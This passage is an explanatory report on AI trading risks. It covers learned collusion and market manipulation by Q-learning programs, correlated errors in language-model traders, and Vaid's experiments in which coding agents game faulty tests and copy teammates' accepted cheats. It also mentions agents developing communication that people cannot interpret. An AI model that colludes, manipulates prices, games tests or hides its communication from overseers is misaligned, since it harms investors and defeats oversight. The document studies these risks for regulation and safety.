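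The two fines came to about £61.6 million. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added a limit of $4 billion per basket in London. This limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it is nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade. Any fixed limit must allow the firm's largest genuine trades, so it will also allow mistakes of the same size.

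Controls seem to have improved since. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined, although some had tested their algorithms in too few scenarios or had not settled who was responsible for which control. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has tried to close some of the gaps with its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing says a block does not count as hard if the trading desk can override it, and that limits must apply to the parent order as well as to each child order.

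### When the program chooses its own strategy

All these safeguards depend on a firm knowing what its program should do and who is responsible for each order, and having a safe state to return to when something goes wrong.

Knowing who is responsible is the easiest of these to preserve. A program that develops its own strategy still has to trade through somebody's account, and the EU regulation already requires firms to trace each order to its source. Identifying who is responsible gets harder when customers connect their own AI agents to a broker.

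Even Knight had no clearly safe state to return to, because going back to the previous software spread the fault. It may not always be possible to switch off a capable AI system, and even when it is, stopping a program in the middle of a hedge leaves its owner exposed. If many firms switch off similar programs at once, buyers may disappear as they did in the 2010 flash crash.

Safeguards against a failure like Knight's depend on the firm knowing what its program is supposed to do, and that assumption fails outright when the program learns its own strategy. Knight's engineers could compare the faulty server with seven correct ones, but a learned strategy has no correct version to check against. A program that keeps learning can also change its behaviour without any update for a second technician to review. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a major untested change, and notes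 that the EU's algorithmic trading rules do not specifically address AI. Real-time monitoring is also harder, because staff can't easily recognise unusual trading if they don't know what is usual for the program. Even the throttle may not apply, since ESMA lets firms justify leaving it out when a strategy does not run as a pre-set series of repeats.

A cap on total exposure would have stopped Knight's program whatever the cause of the fault, and it would work equally well on a neural network. Firms that let programs choose their own strategies should therefore rely on such caps more, and set them lower, than they would for programs whose behaviour they can predict. But a cap limits only the size of a program's exposure, so a program could still manipulate prices, or learn to avoid competing with other programs, without coming near its limit.

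## Trading programs that learn to collude and manipulate

Limits on order size and exposure stop a program from trading too much, but they don't stop a group of programs from doing harm by trading too little. When a few traders learn that a share is worth more than its price, each makes more money if they all buy cautiously, because the price then rises less, and the investors who sell to them lose out. Traders who agreed to do this would be running a cartel. In simulations, learning programs have ended up doing it without agreeing to, exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

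The main experiments on financial markets are in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024). The three economists put learning programs into a simulated market and compared the programs' trading with what theory predicts for perfectly rational traders. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, issued a later version of the paper in 2025.

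### The market, and why holding back pays

The simulated market extends a standard model that Albert Kyle, one of the economists who later studied the flash crash, published in 1985. It has four kinds of participant:

- A few speculators know what the asset is really worth.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to its worth.
- Long-term investors ignore news and simply buy more when the price is lower.
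- A market maker sets the price, trying to keep down both its pricing errors and the cost of holding unsold stock.

In each round, the asset gets a new value, the speculators and noise traders place their orders, and the market maker sets one price. A speculator earns the difference between the asset's value and its price on every share it buys. Speculators cannot see anyone else's orders.

A hypothetical example illustrates the temptation to collude. Suppose two speculators know a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents.

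| | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 3,333 | 67 cents | $1,111 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 2,500 | 50 cents | $1,250 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 2,500 and 3,750 | 62.5 cents | $938 and $1,406 |

Two traders do better if both hold back than if both compete, but each does better still by competing while the other holds back. Rational traders who met only once would therefore compete.

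Economists usually measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. If the two speculators in the example averaged $1,200 each, Δ would be about 0.64. According to Hall, the simulated speculators came close to full cartel profits in some environments.

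### How the programs learn

The speculators use Q-learning. Each keeps a table that holds, for every situation and every possible order size, an estimate of the profit that will follow. After each round it revises one entry. In the usual notation:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + ρ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the order the program placed and π is the profit it just made. The last term is the highest value the table currently gives for the next situation, s′. Both ρ and α are between 0 and 1; ρ sets how much future profit counts, and α sets how far one new result shifts the old estimate.

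The program usually picks the order with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries another order at random, but does so less often as training goes on.

Dou and colleagues deliberately kept these programs simple. A program's only memory of the past is the asset's value and price in the previous round, and it doesn't record even its own last order. The update rule doesn't refer to rivals, so a program that ends up cooperating does so only because cooperative orders have scored well in its table.

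### Collusion by punishment

One way speculators can sustain collusion is by retaliating against a rival that stops cooperating. A speculator can't see its rival's trades, but it knows last round's price and what the asset was worth. In the example, a speculator that stops cooperating pushes the price up by 62.5 cents instead of 50. If random orders normally move the price by only a cent or two, its rival can detect the change from the extra 12.5 cents.

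In the simulations, when the price deviated far enough, the other programs traded about as aggressively as they would in open competition, and everyone's profits fell. Economists described this strategy, called a price-trigger strategy, for human cartels in 1984. Because the programs react to the price itself, a large random order could presumably set off a punishment even when every program is still colluding.

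In the example, a speculator that stops colluding earns an extra $156 once but loses $139 in each round of punishment, so two rounds outweigh the gain. With five speculators, the one-time gain rises to $400, but the loss rises to only $222 a round. This fits Dou and colleagues' finding that collusion is stronger when there are fewer speculators and when they give more weight to future profits.

Punishment can sustain collusion only if prices reveal what the speculators have been doing and the speculators' orders don't move the price so much that no profit is left to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can't meet both conditions when random trading is heavy or when prices are efficient, meaning that they closely track what the asset is worth. The learning programs also failed to develop price triggers in these cases.

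When this kind of collusion arises, it makes prices less informative. In the example, competition closes two-thirds of the gap between price and true worth, while the cartel closes only half. Liquidity also falls in the simulations, probably because each share the speculators order conveys more information and so moves the price further. Paradoxically, the programs rely on informative prices to detect each other's orders. A market full of such programs could never have perfectly informative prices, because those prices would enable the collusion that makes them less informative.

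### Collusion by bad luck

The other route involves no retaliation at all. It comes from a bias in the update rule, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

Suppose that aggressive buying earns an average of $1,400 and cautious buying an average of $1,200, and that a program's table lists both figures correctly. Random orders can raise or lower the profit from aggressive buying by $5,000. This example uses an α of 0.1 and leaves out future profits.

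- After an unlucky round that loses $3,600, the estimate for aggressive buying falls to 0.9 × $1,400 − 0.1 × $3,600 = $900. Cautious buying now looks better, so the program switches to it. It rarely tries aggressive buying again, and the wrong estimate stays in the table.
- After a lucky round that earns $6,400, the estimate rises to $1,900. The program keeps buying aggressively, and later results bring the estimate back towards $1,400.

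The programs therefore correct an estimate that good luck has made too high, but not one that bad luck has made too low. Over many rounds, they drop the aggressive strategies that would have made them compete. In the study by Anand and colleagues, Q-learning investors fled a healthy mutual fund for much the same reason. A smaller α helps but slows learning. At 0.01, the same loss would lower the estimate only to $1,350.

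This route appears where the punishment route fails, in markets with heavy random trading or efficient prices. The two routes do not cover every market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, reports collusive profits when random trading is light and when it is heavy, but not in between. At moderate levels, there may be too much noise for a program to detect a rival's order, but too little to deter it from a good strategy.

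Both routes affect the market similarly, reducing liquidity and making prices respond too little to news. But "collusion" is a loose term for the bad-luck version, because no program punishes another for trading aggressively. A newcomer that did so could take the $1,406 from the example in every round. Dou and colleagues accept that the extra profits last only if all the speculators use equally naive algorithms.

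That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because firms often share suppliers and training data. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well even when each trader makes mistakes, but only if the mistakes are independent.

### Programs that plan ahead

Collusion makes prices move too little, but the same three economists have since studied programs that make prices move too much. In their follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the speculators use a more advanced method called coupled Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning only reacts to past results, but the coupled version has some built-in structure that helps it anticipate how events will unfold.

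The follow-up study's market also includes trend-chasing investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the result as coordinated manipulation of these investors.

In Goldstein's account, good news raises the asset's true value. The programs buy together and push the price above that new value, and the trend-chasers follow. The programs then sell until the price falls back to where the news alone would have put it, profiting from both the rise and the fall.

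For example, suppose news raises a share's value from $10 to $11, and the programs buy until the price reaches $11. If trend-chasers add 50 cents for every dollar the price has just risen (a loop gain of 0.5), they raise it by another 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on towards $12. Programs that bought between $10 and $11 can sell to them above $11 for a profit, and the trend-chasers lose money when the price falls back.

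This works only if the programs coordinate their trades, because one that sold early would end the price rise early for the others. Goldstein says the mechanism resembles the price triggers in the earlier study but is more complicated. Programs using ordinary Q-learning did not find it. Goldstein considers this result more worrying than the first because the strategy makes prices volatile and fragile as well as inaccurate. He doesn't estimate how large such swings would be in a real market.

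If the result holds more widely, better algorithms won't necessarily fix the problem, because more capable learners might avoid the bad-luck bias and still learn to manipulate the market.

### Offences that depend on agreement or intent

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. In the United States, rivals who set the same high price just by watching one another have usually broken no law, and prosecutors look for messages, meetings or other signs of a deal. Goldstein attributes this approach to regulators' assumption that people would struggle to keep up a cartel without communicating. Experiments with human subjects support that assumption, so a lack of communication is decent evidence that human traders have not formed a cartel, but hardly any evidence that learning programs have not.

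Manipulation offences often depend on a state of mind. The US offence of spoofing, which Navinder Sarao admitted, requires an intent to cancel the order. A Q-learning program has only a table of numbers, and its owner may have asked only for profit, so neither may have had the required intent. EU and UK market abuse rules also cover trades that are likely to give a misleading signal about a price, even if no one can prove intent. These rules might apply to the planning programs, which push prices away from true worth. They fit the colluding programs poorly, because no law obliges a trader to act on everything it knows, and a court could hardly order a firm to trade more aggressively.

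The problem is smaller when AI agents write to each other in plain language, because they leave a record. Some agents running shops have fixed prices this way. But Hall warns that agents trained together can also develop ways to communicate that people can't interpret.

At the ECB forum, Goldstein called for a change in the "regulatory paradigm" when programs trade alongside people. He argued that regulators can't rely on evidence of communication or intent, and that studying each algorithm alone is not enough, because each one learns from an environment made up of the others. He also wanted academics, regulators and firms to work together. He did not say what the new legal test should be.

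One way to detect collusion is to test how programs behave. Researchers who study pricing algorithms force one program to undercut the others and watch whether the others retaliate and then return to high prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes several uses of this method. A regulator could require the same test for trading programs in a simulator, without asking what anyone intended. In *Winning at Any Cost* (2021), Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues had three learning agents play a version of rock paper scissors and found distinct stages in their choices that a prevention system might learn to recognise. But a test for retaliation would miss collusion that arises by bad luck, because it involves no retaliation. To detect that kind, a regulator would have to compare the programs' profits or order sizes with a competitive benchmark,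 which is easy in a simulation but very hard in a real market.

### Hall's trader that profits from instability

In a May 2024 speech, Hall built on these experiments by imagining two trading programs that use neural networks. "Val" looks for assets whose price differs from their fair value. "Flo" analyzes other traders' behavior and tries to profit from what they are about to do.

Flo, the program that predicts other traders, is the bigger worry. Sudden shifts in buying and selling hurt a value trader, but Flo can profit from them. Hall asked why it would not then act to make such shifts larger or more likely. At the extreme, Flo would learn that unstable markets offer the best returns and would amplify any shock. People might not notice on an ordinary day, because this behavior would appear only during a shock.

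As Hall acknowledged, human traders already have this incentive, and market abuse rules hold it in check. He suggested three kinds of remedy for programs:

- **Training and control.** Firms should test programs in simulated markets alongside other learning agents, monitor them constantly, and set tight risk and stop-loss limits.
- **Alignment with the rules.** Firms should train programs to follow the regulators' rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a written "constitution", and repeat the training so that they don't forget it. Tests should check that a program values compliance itself and has not just learned to avoid getting caught.
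- **Stress tests.** These should search for the conditions in which a program would amplify a shock, and should continue after launch in case its behaviour changes.

The stress tests seem the most useful of the three because they look directly for the behaviour that causes harm. They have to search actively for it because a small change in a neural network's input can sometimes cause a large change in its output. In a well-known example, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after the image was altered too slightly for people to see. A tiny change in prices might similarly flip a trading program from buying to heavy selling.

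The other two remedies have weaknesses. Training a program on the rule book can't teach it to avoid tacit collusion if the rules don't prohibit it. Stop-loss limits protect the firm, but stop-loss selling contributed to the flash crash, and Hall himself listed similar stop-loss practices among the causes of herding.

In October 2025 Hall told a committee of MPs that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a speech that the Bank's *Speeches* page lists as an address to a workshop on quantitative finance. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that he warned of collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity, which had dried up in the flash crash.

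### Would this happen in a real market?

The simulated market is extremely simple, with one asset, a handful of informed traders and one trade per round, and the speculators know exactly what the asset is worth. Goldstein replies that AI experiments avoid a common weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory, because the algorithms can't tell a simulation from the real thing. That is true of a Q-learning table, but it doesn't address the differences between the simulated market and a real one. The 2024 paper is more modest and describes itself as a qualitative proof of concept.

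Research on shops gives some reason to think the effect doesn't depend on one artificial set-up. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) varied how simulated customers behaved, from textbook demand to more subjective preferences, and the pricing agents still reached prices above the competitive level without needing to communicate. But shops can see each other's prices, which makes it much easier to monitor a rival than in a noisy financial market.

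Training time is a weaker objection to the risk of learned collusion than it used to be. In early Q-learning studies of pricing, programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to learn, and made costly mistakes throughout. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer method on two simulated sellers, which could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of runs, the punishments they had learned were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. Completing 50,000 rounds would take about 200 years at one round per trading day, but about 14 hours at one per second. If learned collusion appears in finance, it is therefore more likely to appear in fast trading, where results come back within seconds. An investor who has to wait months to find out whether a share was cheap gets far too few results to learn this way.

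A stronger objection is that opponents keep changing in real markets. In the experiments, the same programs face one another until their strategies settle. Real firms update their software, enter and leave markets, and compete with people who have information the programs lack. A punishment strategy that works against one rival may not work against the next. Goldstein and his co-authors are now studying markets that mix people and programs, and he expects human traders to stay in the market because of what they know. For now, learned punishment looks most plausible where a few firms trade the same thing with each other all day, and least plausible in the shares of large companies, where a newcomer can easily take profit that others pass up.

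Nobody has yet documented a case in a real financial market. Dou and colleagues cite Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, as saying there was evidence that high-frequency trading machines were starting to cooperate, but a regulator's remark is much weaker evidence than a published case. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the method is not confined to laboratories. However, Hall's impression was that firms mostly used simpler methods than neural networks, which fits a survey he cited by the Dutch markets regulator. That survey is more than two years old, and most of the trading firms in it thought reinforcement learning was promising.

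The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that, where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that research on pricing algorithms faces a general difficulty because firms may adopt better pricing models at the same time as ones that learn, which makes the effects hard to separate.

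In finance, most researchers can't make even a comparison like the German one because, as Goldstein notes, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that learned collusion isn't happening. Regulators are better placed to investigate because EU rules already require firms to know which algorithm is behind each order. A regulator could collect those records and check whether prices respond more slowly to news after several firms in the same market switch to learning programs.

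## Language-model traders that make the same mistake at the same time

The programs that learned to collude started with no knowledge of markets and learned everything by trading with one another. A language model gets most of its tendencies before it starts trading, from training data that probably overlaps with the data rival companies used for their models. If those tendencies include the same errors, models trading for thousands of separate accounts could misjudge a share's value in the same direction at the same time, without communicating.

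Before language models could trade, economists already worried that trading models would make the same mistake at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a 2020 warning by Gensler and Bailey that uniform deep-learning models may increase herding. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues measured how similar language models' trades are, then tested in a simulated market whether that similarity does harm.

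### Errors that don't average out

Averaging normally protects a crowd from its members' errors, but only if those errors are unrelated. If one trader pays too much and another too little, their orders roughly cancel, and the more traders there are, the less any one error matters.

Ross and colleagues split each order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards the true value. λ measures an agent's aggressiveness as the number of shares it buys per dollar of mispricing. If λ is 1.5 and a share worth $120 trades at $100, the corrective part is 30 shares. The remainder is whatever trading the mispricing does not explain, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that buys 36 shares has a remainder of 6, perhaps because the price had been rising or the news was upbeat.

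Now take N agents whose remainders each have variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the remainders consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) cross terms of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

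The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not depend on N, so adding agents never brings the variance below ρσ². In effect, each remainder has a private part, which tends to cancel out across agents, and a common part that all agents share.

For the models that Ross and colleagues tested, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. The formula then gives these figures:

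| Number of agents | Variance of the average remainder | If the agents were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Averaging the orders of even an unlimited number of these agents would shrink the remainder only about as much as averaging those of two independent agents (0.021 divided by 0.010). The gap matters more if each new agent also brings new money, because the combined order, rather than the average order, then moves the price. With 100 agents, the combined remainder is typically about seven times as large as it would be if they were independent.

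Copies of a single model can be even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model bet on 50 questions with known answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68, so the ten provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. That difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents added little.

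### Do better models agree more?

Ross and colleagues estimated ρ by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the mispricing, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and they averaged the answers. They then fitted each model's orders to the mispricing and compared the remainders, the parts of the orders that the fit did not explain, for all 21 pairs of models.

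Pairs of models with higher general ability had more similar remainders. This held whether ability was measured by exam questions or by people's preferences between chatbots' answers, neither of which involves trading. Ability and shared ownership together accounted for about half of the variation between pairs. Nearly all of that came from ability, since pairs from the same company were not detectably more alike than other pairs.

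If that is right, a regulator can't solve the problem by telling firms to buy from different suppliers. Each firm also has a reason to pick the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with more variety. But the finding about companies is the weakest of the set. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only three or four of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. With so few, the paper could easily have missed a real effect.

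The link with ability is also open to some doubt. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide less information than 21 independent observations would. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, and random noise lowers the correlation between two models even if they reason alike. Averaging five answers reduces that noise but does not remove it. The remainders also include sensible reactions to the trend and to analysts' views, so a ρ of 0.48 does not measure the correlation between mistakes.

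Ross and colleagues' regressions show only that ρ rises with ability. The claim in the paper's title also requires the floor, ρ multiplied by σ², to rise. It might not, because a better model may have smaller remainders as well as more similar ones, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge.

### A market that the models improved, then wrecked

The second experiment was a 100-round market in one asset. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 a third of the way through, then dropped to $90 at the two-thirds mark. Traders running one language model shared the market with random noise traders. The model traders received a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, recent prices, and their own cash and holdings. Ross and colleagues varied the share of model traders and ran each set-up five times.

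The price followed the true value more closely when there were more model traders, and the most aggressive model did best. Large orders are dangerous when they feed a loop of selling, but in this market every large order pushed the price back toward the true value.

The third experiment added eight pieces of market commentary to what every trader read in every round. In one version, the commentary was generic with no consistent direction, and every order the models placed still pushed the price towards the true value. In the other, all eight pieces said the displayed estimate was 25-30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. A model that follows this advice will value a $120 share at about $92 to $96. If the share trades at $100, the model sells when it should buy, and so does every other model trader.

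| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average pricing error with good information | Orders in the right direction under false commentary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite, then Flash) | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

Under false commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large in a market of only model traders as in one of only noise traders. Only the most capable of the three models placed orders that were wrong more often than right. This fits the paper's thesis, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

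The reversal is evidence about the effects of shared information, but it is weaker evidence that models think alike. The models all read the same false commentary, so their errors would have matched even if the models had been quite different. The commentary was also unanimous and constant, and it came with instructions. Ross and colleagues did not test how people would have handled it. It would not have affected a simple program that used only the displayed estimate.

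The paper states most of the other limits. All the evidence comes from a simulated market with a single asset and simplified liquidity. The false-commentary experiment had only three runs per condition. The models were mostly small and cheap, and none was among the strongest available in September 2026. The team did not test in the market what happens as the number of agents grows, so the floor is calculated from a measured correlation, not observed.

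In a real market, the false story could come from another trader. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulation in which a program learned to use a language model's social media posts to mislead a trader that followed public mood. This raised the program's profit by about 50%.

### The case that AI traders steady markets

Noise traders are an easy standard to beat, so it is more useful to compare language models with the people they would replace. The best evidence from that comparison favours the models.

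In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its finance professionals with language models. Hansen and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve system. In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds if it copies the majority regardless of its own signal.

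In a second version, there is usually no news and the asset is still worth 50. The market maker can't tell whether there has been news, but informed traders can, so the price moves too slowly and copying earlier traders is sometimes profitable.

| | Finance professionals | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always news: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Always news: herded | 5% | 0% |
| News uncertain: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
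| News uncertain: herded | 6% | 0% |

Bubbles and panics grow when people set aside what they know because everyone else is buying or selling. If AI traders rarely do this, a market with more of them should have fewer bubbles. Hansen and Lee add that relying on private information should make traders' reactions to news more varied. Together with the second experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which model traders corrected prices quickly, this is a serious argument. It is based on a direct comparison with people, which most of the alarming studies lack.

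The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment avoided herding, but largely because they ignored the trading history. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. A model calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even after a bad signal, so the model should have bought. The models herded in 47% of cases when Hansen and Lee prompted them to make the most profitable decisions. Firms that deploy trading agents will surely prompt them for profit too. This kind of herding does add real information to the price, but Hansen and Lee accept that it makes the implications for stability less clear.

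The models were also easy to confuse. They followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 51% of the time when the colours were swapped. With the swapped colours, they bought on bad news or sold on good news in a quarter of decisions. The four models in the main experiment are now old, so newer ones may do better on both counts.

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because the two teams studied different things. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, every trader drew its own signal. If a thousand agents read the same newswire instead, each can rely entirely on its own reading and still place the same order as the rest. Hansen and Lee's definition would not count this as herding, because no agent copied another, but the effect on the price is the same. AI traders probably reduce the instability that comes from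 traders copying one another, but whether they reduce instability overall depends on how much of their information they share.

Some simulated markets are unstable. The survey of trading agents describes one with up to 1,000 model investors in which optimism spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

### Identical models that disagreed

Copies of a model do not always act alike. In the European Central Bank's mutual fund study, described earlier, identical language models made different choices when the economy was middling. *Ex Machina*, the full paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives the game's exact payoffs, which help explain why.

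The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose whether to leave. Leaving pays 1. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out, so those who leave impose a cost on those who stay. If W investors leave and the strength of the economy is θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, then staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Leaving is best when θ is below 0.5, whatever the others do, and staying is best when θ is above about 0.77, even if everyone else leaves. Between those values, the correct decision depends on a guess about how many others will leave. At 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the 29 others do, and the two choices pay the same when 20 others leave.

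The language models, all copies of DeepSeek's R1, did the arithmetic almost perfectly. They calculated a break-even number of 20 for a θ of 0.6, and their answers matched theory at nearly every other value of θ too. But they made different guesses about what the others would do. Some expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, some expected them to play safe, and some treated either choice as equally likely. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make identical models reason differently.

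Traders that run on the same model don't always act alike. They may agree closely when a problem has one natural answer, such as how to react to an analyst's downgrade, and diverge when it has several. This is somewhat reassuring about panics, where the right move depends on what everyone else does. But that reassurance could easily fail, because the copies may still follow the same rule. When each model received its own noisy reading of the economy, all 30 adopted the rule of leaving if the reading fell below a threshold. In one run, 16 left and 14 stayed, entirely because their readings differed. Had they all received the same wrong reading, they would presumably have left or stayed together.

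The Q-learning investors withdrew from a healthy fund only when there was a chance of default. Without that chance, they behaved sensibly, leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above. The chance of default did not change the average payoff or affect the language models, but the Q-learners did not learn to ignore it even after 500,000 rounds of practice. They all converged on a choice that made them poorer, unlike the colluding programs in the earlier experiments, which increased their own profits.

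Anand and colleagues conclude that the AI's design is itself a source of instability. The evidence is strong within this game, because only the design changed. But the researchers used a single language model, and real investors in a troubled fund could also wait, sell part of their holding, or read about what others were doing.

### Published trading agents under stress

Neither of these simulations used the trading agents that researchers have published for others to copy. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs and examined the code of the seven that had released it. None of the seven had code outside the language model that enforced a limit on losses or positions. None of the 15 designs described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the model's output.

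The two researchers then measured how three current language models react to price falls and to false news, and built simulated markets from those reactions. The models often sold everything they held in response to a single unconfirmed report. When enough agents did so at about the same time, the market crashed over a report that would otherwise have barely moved prices. Some agents also made ordinary price falls worse without any attack. Mixing models reduced the damage in some tests but did not prevent a crash.

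The three models differed in how readily they acted on false reports. One mostly refused to act on several of them, usually writing that the news needed confirmation, and a simulated market made up of its copies stayed stable in those cases. This partly supports the view that better judgement can steady a market, although the same model was misled by other reports.

Two simple controls outside the model, an automatic freeze after a sudden price move and a hard limit on each agent's losses, together removed nearly all of the extra damage. Loss limits helped when they stopped an agent from trading, but limits that made it sell its holdings usually turned a fall into a collapse, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits. Stop-loss orders had the same effect in the flash crash. Exchange-style price bands were less reliable and did not trigger in many of the simulated crashes.

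Wang and Saxena tested stripped-down agents in a thin, simplified market, so their results show how agents could make the same mistake together but not how likely that is. The research designs are not finished products, and a broker's checks would still apply to anyone who connected one to a live account. There is little evidence on how such agents would perform in practice. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies that tested a complete trading system, and only 47 of those reported explicit transaction costs.

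### Do agents copy each other's misconduct?

In the cases so far, agents acted alike because they reason similarly or read similar information. They might also imitate one another. The best evidence for this comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions banned any trick to get past the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a file showing what their teammates had submitted. These are the rates for the model that Vaid tested most:

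| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the file marked it as rejected, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A teammate's warning in the team chat reduced cheating if it came before the cheat was accepted, but when it came afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated. Just telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted led many to cheat before they had seen anyone else do it.

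To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and nothing was labelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

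Only part of this applies to markets. Traders at rival firms can't read each other's code, and they see little beyond prices and volumes. Hansen and Lee's models gave almost no weight to other people's trades, even when those trades were visible. The programming task was also unusual because it could not be completed honestly, so a teammate's cheat showed how to succeed as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed.

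The closer parallel is a single firm whose trading agents share a memory or a log of past trades. An order that passes the firm's automatic checks looks much like a submission marked as accepted. If one agent finds a banned tactic that the checks miss, the others may copy it from the log. The risk would be greatest when managers have set a profit target that the agents can't reach honestly. A firm could reduce this risk by deleting rejected or suspicious trades from the shared record, although Vaid did not test this.

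The choice of model may matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is a counterexample to the idea that more capable models always fail together. However, Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a competitor, so the ranking may depend on the task.

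### Project Logos

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulation of portfolio managers. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the simulation will compare managers that follow fixed rules with ones that use language models. It will look at how the models interpret information, divide up money and respond to constraints over time, and at what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project is still running and has not reported results.

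The comparison with rule-following managers should be more informative than one with random traders. But a simulation can't measure ρ for agents trading real money, which is the figure that matters most. Economists have long had ways to measure herding, for example by checking whether more investors buy the same share in the same period than chance would explain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such measures to live trading by AI agents, and none that had recorded coordination between firms in a live market. A broker with thousands of agent-run accounts would already have much of the data needed for a first estimate.

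## Brokerage accounts opened to AI agents in 2026

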